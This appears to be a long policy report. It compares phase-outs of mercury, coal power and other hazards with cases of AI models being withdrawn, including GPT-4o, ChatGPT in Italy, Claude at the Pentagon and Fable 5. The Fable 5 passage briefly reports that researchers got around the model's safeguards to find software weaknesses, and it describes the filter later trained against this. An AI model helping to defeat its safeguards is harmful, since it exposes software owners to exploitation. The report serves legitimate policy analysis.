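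Mercury is such a small part of a miner's costs that scarcity is likely to matter more than price. A trade ban would also have to stop production inside mining countries. Indonesia is the largest user in Keane and colleagues' list. *Indonesian Artisanal and Small-Scale Gold Mining* reports that mercury became cheaper and easier to find there despite restrictions on world trade, because domestic supply had grown.

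The Minamata Convention's *Draft OESG Scientific Report* (2026) estimates that human activity released 1,860 tonnes of mercury into the air in 2022, slightly less than the peak of 1,980 tonnes in 2018. Gold mining accounted for about 930 tonnes (half the total) and coal for about 335 tonnes (18 per cent).

| Source | Change in mercury emissions, 2010–2022 |
|---|---|
| Gold mining | +49% |
| Cement | +26% |
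| Metal production | +18% |
| Coal combustion | −21% |
| Chlorine plants | −49% |

The gold figures are uncertain, and some of the increase may reflect better records. Mercury emissions from coal fell while the world was burning more of it, because filters and scrubbers can remove much of the mercury from a power station's exhaust. The treaty requires no more than such controls, and coal's carbon dioxide is left to the climate negotiations.

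### What "phase-down" means for coal

In November 2021, governments at the UN climate conference in Glasgow considered a draft agreement that called for faster efforts towards a "phase-out" of unabated coal power, which comes from plants that do not capture their carbon dioxide. At the closing session India, with support from China, asked to change "phase-out" to "phase-down". Several countries objected, but they accepted the change because the agreement needed everyone's consent.

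The final text "calls upon" countries to accelerate their efforts. Unlike the HFC phase-down, it gives no baseline, percentage or deadline, and a government can approve a new coal plant without breaking it. The original wording would have been no more binding, because under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own climate target and decides how to meet it. The change in wording mattered mainly as a signal to investors and as a precedent, and governments used "phase-down" again at their 2023 conference in Dubai.

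### Record demand, with less coal power in China and India

The world used 8.84 billion tonnes of coal in 2025, a record, and will use about 8.94 billion in 2026, according to the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). Power stations burn about two thirds of it. China uses more than half of the world's coal, and its power sector alone burns about a third of the world total.

The 2026 increase reverses an earlier forecast of a decline. Conflict in the Middle East cut shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz, and countries with spare coal plants used them more as gas prices rose. South Korea's coal-fired generation was 30 per cent higher in the first quarter than a year earlier. A strong El Niño is also raising demand for cooling in Asia and reducing hydropower. If the conflict eases, the IEA expects coal demand to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2027.

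Even so, coal is losing ground in electricity generation. In 2025, coal power fell in both China and India, the first time in half a century that it had fallen in both in the same year. A wet monsoon explains part of India's fall, but in China new renewable power more than met the growth in demand in the first half of the year. Renewables are set to generate more electricity than coal worldwide in 2026, according to REGlobal (2026), which summarises another IEA report.

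Countries are still building coal plants. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks power stations, counted about 44 gigawatts of new coal capacity worldwide in 2024 and 25 gigawatts of closures. China alone opened about 78 gigawatts in 2025. Coal generation can still fall if each plant runs for fewer hours, and Chinese officials value the plants as a reserve for when wind, solar or hydropower falls short. But owners will want to recover their investment, so the new plants could make a later phase-out more expensive.

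### How Britain closed its last coal plant

Coal supplied about 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012. The last plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024.

European air-quality rules led some of the oldest coal plants to close first. Under a 2001 directive, owners could either fit equipment to meet limits on sulphur and other pollutants, or run their plants for no more than 20,000 hours from 2008 and close them by the end of 2015. Owners of about 8 gigawatts, more than a quarter of Britain's coal capacity, chose to close their plants.

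Britain also added its own carbon tax to the European carbon price in 2013, and the tax reached about £18 a tonne in 2015. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a modern gas plant about 0.4, so the tax added £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and £7 to one from gas. That gave gas a £9 advantage when wholesale electricity sold for around £40. Gas had also become cheaper, and coal's share of generation fell from 22 per cent in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2016.

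Existing gas plants could replace coal, so the switch needed little construction. Subsidised wind farms then grew from about 5 per cent of generation in 2012 to more than a quarter by 2023, and the country used less electricity overall. The government did not announce that it intended to end coal power until November 2015, when the decline was well under way. The deadline gave the remaining owners a reason not to invest in their plants, but the tax and the pollution rules had caused most of the decline.

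### Germany paid owners to close

Germany still mined large amounts of lignite, a soft and especially polluting coal, while Britain had lost most of its mining jobs decades earlier. A 2020 German law lowers coal power capacity to 30 gigawatts by 2022, 17 by 2030 and zero by 2038 at the latest.

Owners of hard-coal plants bid for compensation in auctions, and the lowest bids relative to the emissions saved generally won. The maximum price fell over time, and the government could eventually close the remaining plants without paying, so owners who waited risked getting less or nothing. In the first auction, the government paid €317 million to close 4.8 gigawatts, or about €66,000 per megawatt. One of the winning plants, Moorburg in Hamburg, had opened only five years earlier. The lignite companies RWE and LEAG negotiated up to €4.35 billion in compensation between them, and the government promised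 mining regions up to €40 billion for new industry and infrastructure.

This made the exit easier to accept but slower and more expensive. Some of the money may also have gone to plants that rising European carbon prices would have closed anyway. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany brought back reserve coal plants, but RWE agreed that year to stop burning lignite by 2030, eight years earlier than planned. Britain kept a few coal units on standby that winter and still met its 2024 deadline.

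### Which explanation fits?

Mercury and coal power have persisted partly because substitutes are missing or costly. Mercury-free mining works and can raise a miner's income, but a miner who needs cash today cannot pay for the equipment. Chinese PVC makers also have an established alternative to mercury, but switching would mean replacing their raw material and much of their equipment. Wind and solar are cheap alternatives to coal, but a grid also needs power on still, dark evenings, which Britain could get from its gas plants. A new wind farm also has to compete with coal plants that are already paid for.

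The number of users helps explain why mercury is hard to end in gold mining, but hardly explains the persistence of coal power. Inspectors cannot visit 15 million miners, while the world has only a few thousand coal power stations, each easy to find and with a known owner. A few users can also cause delay, as 70 Chinese PVC plants have been enough to hold up a global deadline. Governments could set end dates for fluorescent lamps, which had far more users than there are miners using mercury, because they could regulate the manufacturers. Dispersed users are a serious obstacle mainly when the supply is also dispersed or hidden, as with skin-lightening creams containing mercury, which traders still sell despite the ban.

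Dependence best explains both cases. For a mining family, giving up mercury can mean a day without income, and for a government, closing coal plants can mean blackouts or higher bills when gas runs short. That fear can change policy quickly, as it did in 2026, when coal use rose, Japan lifted restrictions on payments to coal plants, and the United States postponed closures. But dependence can be reduced, or people can be compensated for their losses. Germany compensated its coal regions, and Britain had few miners left to compensate. No one has offered small-scale gold miners comparable compensation.

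Weak treaty duties look more like a result of these difficulties than their cause. Governments accepted firm dates for lamps because lamps were easy to replace, and avoided them for gold mining because mercury was hard to replace there. Britain ended coal power without a treaty requiring it to, although binding European pollution rules helped. Weak duties can also become stronger, as the duty on dental amalgam did after dozens of countries showed that dentists could manage without it. A firm date for gold mining would probably do little until miners can get credit and equipment. A firm date could do much more for PVC production, where there are few plants and the alternative is in commercial use.

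## How long did phase-outs take, and what went with speed?

Britain's exit from coal power took 9, 23 or 68 years, depending on whether the count starts with the government's announcement in 2015, the European pollution directive of 2001 or the Clean Air Act of 1956, which limited smoke from chimneys. Other phase-outs are just as hard to time, so a comparison has to use the same four kinds of date for each.

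### Four dates for nine technologies

The table gives the worldwide end of new use for leaded petrol and CFCs. For asbestos, DDT, PCBs, lead pipes and coal power, it gives one country's dates, because their histories differ so much from place to place. Where the end date is still in the future, the count stops at 2026.

| Technology | First credible evidence | First binding control | End of new use | End of exposure | Years between the dates |
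|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1924 (US) | 1973 (US) | 2021 (Algeria, the last country) | 2021 for car exhaust; lead remains in soil | 49; 48; 0 |
| CFCs | 1974 (US) | 1987 (Montreal Protocol) | 2010 (world) | Not yet (world) | 13; 23; at least 16 |
| Asbestos | 1898 (Britain) | 1931 (Britain) | 1999 (Britain) | Not yet (Britain) | 33; 68; at least 27 |
| DDT on crops | About 1945 (US) | 1967 (US) | 1972 (US) | Not yet (US) | 22; 5; at least 54 |
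| PCBs | 1937 (US) | 1976 (US) | 1984 (US) | Not yet (US) | 39; 8; at least 42 |
| Lead pipes | Before 1900 (US) | 1986 (US) | 1986 (US) | Not yet (US) | At least 86; 0; at least 40 |
| PFAS | 2000 (US) | 2006 (EU, for PFOS only) | Not yet (EU) | Not yet (EU) | 6; at least 20; not started |
| Mercury | 1956 (Japan) | 2017 (Minamata Convention) | Not yet (world) | Not yet (world) | 61; at least 9; not started |
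| Coal power | 1952 (Britain) | 1956 (Britain) | 2024 (Britain) | 2024 for smoke; carbon dioxide remains in the air | 4; 68; 0 |

Several of the starting dates are debatable. London's 1952 smog killed thousands, but household fires produced much of the smoke. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing analysis in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, cites animal tests of PCBs in 1937 as an early warning, although Jensen did not find the chemicals in wildlife until 1966. Scientists had worried about DDT since the mid-1940s, well before *Silent Spring* came out in 1962.

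The median wait between evidence and a first control is 33 years using the dates in the table, but 13 years if we count from 1966 for PCBs and 1962 for DDT.

Exposure ended soon after new use did only for the two fuels, leaded petrol and coal, and even they left lead in the soil and carbon dioxide in the air. For the other five technologies whose new use has ended, exposure has continued for 16 to 54 years so far. The European Environment Agency points out that people knew from the start that CFCs and PCBs were artificial, long-lasting and likely to spread. Regulators could have worked out from this that any problem would take many years to go away, even before they knew what the problem was.

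### How the starting and finishing lines change the answer

The CFC phase-out can look quick or unfinished, depending on which endpoint is used. Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974. The American aerosol ban came 4 years later, a treaty came after 13 years, and most production in industrialised countries ended after 22. The general deadline for ending production worldwide came after 36 years. After 52 years, old foam and refrigerators are still leaking CFCs.

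Leaded petrol took 97 years to phase out, from the refinery deaths of 1924 to the last sale in Algeria. But New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned it almost as soon as the workers died, so there was almost no wait for a first control if those short-lived bans count. The United States took 23 years to go from its first national rules to a ban for road vehicles. Algeria stopped sales ten months after its government announced the decision.

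Countries that started late generally removed lead from petrol faster than those that started early, often by making one very large cut within two years. They could buy unleaded petrol and suitable cars that other countries had already paid to develop. The 97-year total is therefore a poor guide to how long a single government needs once it decides to act.

Counting from the earliest controls also makes the asbestos and coal phase-outs look slower than they were, because those controls weren't meant to end the use of either product. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules required factories to control dust, and the 1956 act was meant to clean up coal smoke.

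### Which conditions went with speed?

A fairer measure of speed counts from the first rule that made companies in a single jurisdiction cut back or stop. For asbestos in Britain, that rule was the 1985 ban on the blue and brown types. The next table shows this measure alongside six conditions that might help a phase-out. The ratings are judgements about the situation at the time of the first rule.

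| Case | Years to end new use | Clear harm signal | Substitute available | Few producers | Producers could profit from change | Enforceable rules | Small installed stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead pipes, US | 0 | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| DDT on crops, US | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| PCBs, US | 8 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CFCs, industrialised countries | 9 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
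| Asbestos, Britain | 14 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Leaded petrol, US | 23 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Coal power, Britain | 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| PFAS, EU | At least 20 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Mercury in gold mining, world | At least 9 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

Finished phase-outs differed most clearly from unfinished ones in having a small number of producers and enforceable rules. Five of the seven finished cases clearly had few producers, and all seven had rules that officials could enforce. The unfinished phase-outs of PFAS and mercury don't clearly have either feature. The link with enforceable rules is partly circular, though, because a legal deadline usually marks the end of new use.

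Neither clear evidence of harm nor an available substitute guarantees a fast phase-out. Doctors have understood mercury poisoning for decades, and the European Environment Agency notes that Japan officially identified Minamata disease in 1956, yet gold miners still have no deadline to stop using mercury. American refiners knew how to make high-octane petrol without lead in 1973 but took another 23 years to stop adding lead.

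The prospect of profit helped the phase-out of CFCs, because DuPont could expect higher margins on the replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude from this that governments should try to win the support of companies that stand to gain. But the use of PCBs and asbestos ended without that incentive. A chapter by Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume found that in virtually every case it reviewed, companies thought it profitable to carry on.

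The effect of installed equipment on speed depends on whether it needs a regular supply of the hazardous substance. Pipes and transformers contain the hazard and need no regular new supply, so a government can end sales quickly, but exposure continues for decades. Owners of cars and power stations keep buying fuel for as long as the equipment runs, which helps explain why leaded petrol and British coal power each took 23 years to phase out despite meeting most of the other conditions. Older refrigerators also needed refills, but recycled CFCs could meet some of that need after production ended.

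### Why nine cases cannot show what caused the speed

The nine cases can cover only a few of the 64 possible combinations of six yes-or-no conditions, and only three pairs of cases differ in a single rating. PCBs and CFCs took almost the same time to phase out, although only CFC producers clearly stood to profit from the change. PCBs had fewer producers than asbestos and were phased out faster. DDT was phased out faster than British coal power, which had a larger installed stock. But each pair also differs in ways the table leaves out. For example, switching insecticides is much easier than replacing a country's power stations, so the installed stock may explain only part of the 18-year gap between DDT and coal.

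Differences in speed may also reflect when the public warnings came. Governments took 13 years to control CFCs and 6 to control the first PFAS, both of which attracted public warnings after 1970. For the older hazards apart from coal smoke, they took between 22 and at least 86 years. By the 1970s, countries had environmental agencies and laws that had not existed when doctors first described asbestos disease. These agencies and laws may have mattered more than any property of the product, although the European Environment Agency found few clear examples of precautionary action even after the 1970s.

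Some bans also look fast because they came when use was already falling. American DDT use had dropped steeply before the 1972 order, and leaded petrol had nearly disappeared from American filling stations by the time of the 1996 ban. Falling use may have made these bans possible, and the bans ended only the use that remained.

The nine phase-outs are also connected, so they provide less evidence than nine independent cases would. Congress gave EPA its powers over PCBs and asbestos in the same law. The same people and companies also appear in multiple cases. Our World in Data notes that Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, was also a pioneer of CFCs.

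### Did the substitute come first?

A deadline may itself produce the substitute, so the table is not necessarily a reason to wait for a substitute before setting one. Dugoua found that patent counts rose sharply after the Montreal Protocol, and that scientific articles followed the same pattern. Articles mentioning the likely CFC substitutes increased by about 500 per cent relative to her comparison chemicals, or 180 per cent under a second method. The rise became statistically clear in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, two to three years after governments signed the protocol.

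She also checked whether consumer concern, rather than the treaty, drove the research. That is unlikely, because patents on substitutes not used in consumer products rose about as much as patents on the others.

Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, argues that the historical record does not strongly support any step in the familiar story, in which science became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed a treaty and companies then invented substitutes. But Dugoua's results at least partly support the last step, since most of the development work came after 1987. The rating for CFC substitutes is "partly" for 1987, and would have been closer to "yes" a few years later.

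A study of Germany's energy transition by Rogge and Johnstone found that phase-out policies raised manufacturers' spending on new technologies far more than other political measures did. Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom cite the study in their chapter of the Koretsky and Stegmaier volume.

### What the wider research adds

Famous cases dominate the research on phase-outs. Chemicals that damage the ozone layer were the subject of 42 per cent of the publications from 1976 to 2005 that Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom found. The chemicals' share fell to 7 per cent after 2016, as researchers turned to fossil fuels. In a companion review in *Phase-out*, Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues counted more than 120 targets, from battery cages for hens to dark-coloured roofs, across 870 publications. They still found that researchers strongly favoured well-known targets and single cases.

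Both reviews cover only English-language publications in one database. Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom coded titles, abstracts and keywords, not full texts, so their figures show what researchers write about, not which phase-outs worked. They conclude that the field still lacks a widely accepted theory and call for systematic comparisons of the conditions that make a phase-out possible. *Coal transitions—part 1* (2021), a systematic map of case studies, found the evidence on coal scattered across research fields. In *Decline by design*, Newell, Trencher and colleagues (2025) report a poor understanding of the variety of policies for winding down carbon-intensive technologies and of how much these policies could cut emissions.

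The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons* have the opposite bias. The agency chose the topics with help from its editors and advisers, and most of the cases are hazards where nobody took preventive action despite warnings. The agency found delays of years or decades between warning and effective action, and sometimes more than a century. The table of dates shows similar delays, but it includes several of the same hazards, so it is not independent confirmation.

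Neither body of work includes much about hazards that governments removed so early that few people remember them, or about harmful products that nobody tried to remove. Including the early removals would probably shorten the typical delay, and including the products nobody tried to remove would lengthen it. Research on the hazards themselves also concentrates on well-known cases. According to the European Environment Agency, the ten best-known substances, including lead and mercury, accounted for about half of all articles on chemicals in the main environmental journals in the decade before its 2013 volume.

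Rinscheid and colleagues argue that the pace of change depends on both whether alternatives are available and how far the established system has already weakened. British coal fits this well, since the country had gas plants ready and its coal plants were losing money. Rinscheid and colleagues also warn against judging a phase-out only by whether the product disappears. DDT left American farms within five years of the first cancellations, but the bans on it coincided with significant growth in pesticide production and use.

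## What has happened when AI systems were withdrawn?

Companies and governments have withdrawn AI systems that people relied on, in one case within hours. Users usually moved to another AI model, so they relied on AI about as much as before. But some public agencies gave up automation altogether, mostly after lawsuits, critical reviews or doubts about whether the system worked.

### Four levels of withdrawal

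Withdrawing an AI system means ending its use where people or organisations already rely on it, so a company's decision not to release a model does not count as withdrawal.

| What is withdrawn | Example | What users can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| One model version | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025 | Use a newer model in the same app |
| One application | Australia stopped its automated welfare-debt system in 2019 | Have staff check each case |
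| A provider's whole service | Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023 | Switch to another provider |
| A general capability | Some American cities banned facial recognition | Identify people by other means |

Only a ban on the technology itself rules out a switch to a rival product, and there are few examples. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 13 American cities that had banned facial recognition. Many of these bans came before the local police had openly adopted the technology, so it is unclear how much existing use they ended.

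### How dependence builds up

According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. These figures don't measure how hard it would be for businesses to give AI up. A business that has reorganised its work around a model could not stop as quickly as one that uses a chatbot to polish emails.

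Managers can build AI into a workflow by requiring staff to use it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American defence official says that staff may not bring in a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once.

Users find it harder to give up a model when their software is connected to it. Developers link their programs to a model through an application programming interface (API), then adjust their instructions and tests to suit how that model responds. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid AI model at home could replace four hours' work on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect a model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from the connections, which users must rebuild when they change models.

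People may also lose the skill to do the work unaided. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres adopted it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop.

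Organisations rarely plan for any of this. In *Invisible Bridges*, an essay on how AI systems end, Madhavan (2025) recommends that they record both a system's technical details and how their teams have adapted to it, and work out in advance how it might fail.

### GPT-4o and its users

Some people become attached to a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day, without warning. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others thought of it as a friend. After they protested, OpenAI restored it within days for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

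OpenAI's second attempt succeeded. In January 2026 it gave two weeks' notice, and on 13 February it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though this could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then it had given newer models a warmer manner and let users adjust it. The six months between the two removals worked much like a phase-out, because most users moved to a substitute while the old model was still available.

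### Fable 5, switched off in an evening

Anthropic, another American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it would disable Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every customer. The company cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

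The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small because less capable models could find the same weaknesses. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to report malicious activity to the government. Access returned on 1 July.

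The episode shows how fast a company can switch off a model, but it shows little about dependence, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and an age check.

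In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to measure dependence. They compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, more Italians began using tools that disguise a user's location.

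The quick recovery could mean that programmers had not needed ChatGPT much, or that they soon found a way around the block. The increased use of location-hiding tools suggests that some did get around it. Few businesses had connected ChatGPT to their own software during the period studied, so a ban today would probably be more disruptive.

### The order to remove Claude

The US military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused.

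On 27 February President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a "supply chain risk". On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the products removed from its systems "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

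| Measure | Court rulings |
|---|---|
| Ban across all federal agencies | A California judge suspended it in March and ruled it unlawful in August |
| Pentagon's label under a military procurement law | The same judge suspended it in March and ruled it unlawful in August |
| Pentagon's label under a 2018 supply chain law | The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |

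The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, but that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing military work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

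Civilian agencies began to stop using Claude in February, but the March ruling suspended the ban while the case continued. In September, Anthropic was still offering Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user, and it extended the offer to the end of October (Will 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

The Pentagon removed Claude but missed its own 180-day deadline, which expired on 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Spanish, confirmed in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The removal took about seven months, even though the Pentagon could give its staff orders and buy replacements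 from Anthropic's competitors.

The military replaced Claude without cutting back on AI. Michael told reporters that people using Maven, a military data platform run by Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. He had been on the government's side of the dispute, so his account is not independent. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon now wanted several. Using several should make it easier to drop a supplier, but it won't make the military less dependent on AI in general.

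### The 61 cancelled public systems

Redden and colleagues found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. The list includes simple automated calculations as well as machine learning, and it predates ChatGPT.

Only 31 of the systems were already in use when they were stopped. Nine were stopped after a trial and three during development, while 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance. Most cancellations had more than one cause.

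| Reason for cancelling | Number of the 61 cases |
|---|---|
| Agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. That often took years. The Netherlands used a welfare-fraud system called SyRI from 2014 until 2020, when a court ruled that it violated human rights. Los Angeles police used PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur, from 2009 to 2020.

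Australia's "robodebt" system, which ran for nearly four years, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the system would assume an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including the months without work, and conclude that the person had claimed too much. The person then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before. By the time the government abandoned the method in late 2019, it had wrongly collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people.

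Robodebt continued despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The welfare claimants it harmed could not switch it off, and the agency that could was using it to recover money. ChatGPT's users, unlike those claimants, would lose something if it were withdrawn, so they have more reason to resist.

The study can't show how often governments cancel such systems, because nobody knows how many similar ones were still running. Most governments keep no public register of the systems they use.

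### Legal powers to withdraw a model

The export controls on Fable 5 and the Pentagon's purchasing rules both depended on national security law. The European Commission has a broader power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate a model and ask the provider to make changes, restrict sales, withdraw the model or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can instead accept binding commitments from the provider. These powers apply to the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere.

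The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

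These systems were narrow, and few outsiders depended on them. If a regulator ordered the deletion of a model that thousands of businesses had built into their products, customers who had done nothing wrong would bear much of the loss. That might make a court more reluctant to approve the order.

Private groups can sue to stop a company's conduct as well as to seek damages. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They argue that practices such as building superintelligence are unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).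 The complaint quotes company executives' warnings of catastrophe. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported. A freeze on new models would leave the models people already use in place.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

ChatGPT and Claude are hosted models. Users send requests to computers that the provider controls and never receive the model itself. The provider can therefore cut everyone off at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

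The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer again. The developer can delete the original files and stop issuing updates, but this does not affect existing copies or versions that other people have modified. In August 2024, for example, the AI company Runway removed the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but other users soon put copies back online.

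Switching off a hosted model achieves less when a model with published weights can do the same work. Anthropic checked which other models could find the software weaknesses described in the Amazon report, and one that succeeded was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. The American order against Fable 5 had no effect on copies of Kimi.

Governments still have some control over open-weight models, because the largest ones need expensive computers, so many people use them through a hosting company. A government can order that company to stop offering them, but users with suitable hardware could keep running the models themselves.

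## Do the conditions behind chemical phase-outs hold for AI?

Three of the six conditions that accompanied fast phase-outs clearly hold for a single AI model running on its provider's computers, but none clearly holds for general-purpose AI as a whole. The ratings below are judgements about the situation in late 2026 and use the same scale as the chemical cases.

| Condition | One hosted model | One open-weight model | General-purpose AI as a whole |
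|---|---|---|---|
| Clear harm signal | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Substitute available | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Few producers | Yes | No | Partly |
| Producers could profit from change | Partly | Unclear | No |
| Enforceable rules | Yes | Partly | No |
| Small installed stock | Partly | No | No |

### Can anyone measure the harm?

Blood lead is measured as a single number in an agreed unit, and it fell within months when refiners cut lead. The closest equivalent for AI is a count of incidents. The public AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. A separate OECD monitor counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025, so the two are clearly not measuring the same thing.

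Both rely heavily on news reports. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that part of the rise reflects greater press attention, and that the reports cover only a fraction of what people experience. The counts are also not adjusted for how much people use AI. The database's total rose by 55 per cent, but if use doubled in the same year, incidents per use fell by 22 per cent. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each one's share of coverage, so a theme's share can fall just because journalists are covering another theme more.

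AI harms should be easier to trace than asbestos disease in one respect. No doctor could tell which manufacturer's asbestos had made Clarence Borel ill, but an AI provider can use its logs to identify which version of a model produced an answer. A bank could compare its error rates before and after changing models, much as American researchers compared lead levels in blood with those in petrol. This would work for frequent, visible errors, such as wrongly refused payments, but it would work badly for diffuse effects with many possible causes, such as declining trust in news.

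Companies hold most of the logs but seldom share what they find because a plaintiff could use a written record of harm against them, according to McGregor (2026) in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, suggests that companies record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make products safer sooner, but it could also hide the kind of internal evidence that lawsuits brought out about asbestos and PFOA. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because governments already have systems for collecting those and companies object less.

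Better records are possible. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing incidents consistently across countries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looks for lessons in how nine safety-critical industries report incidents, including near misses. If reports also gave the model version and the number of uses, a regulator could calculate a rate of harm.

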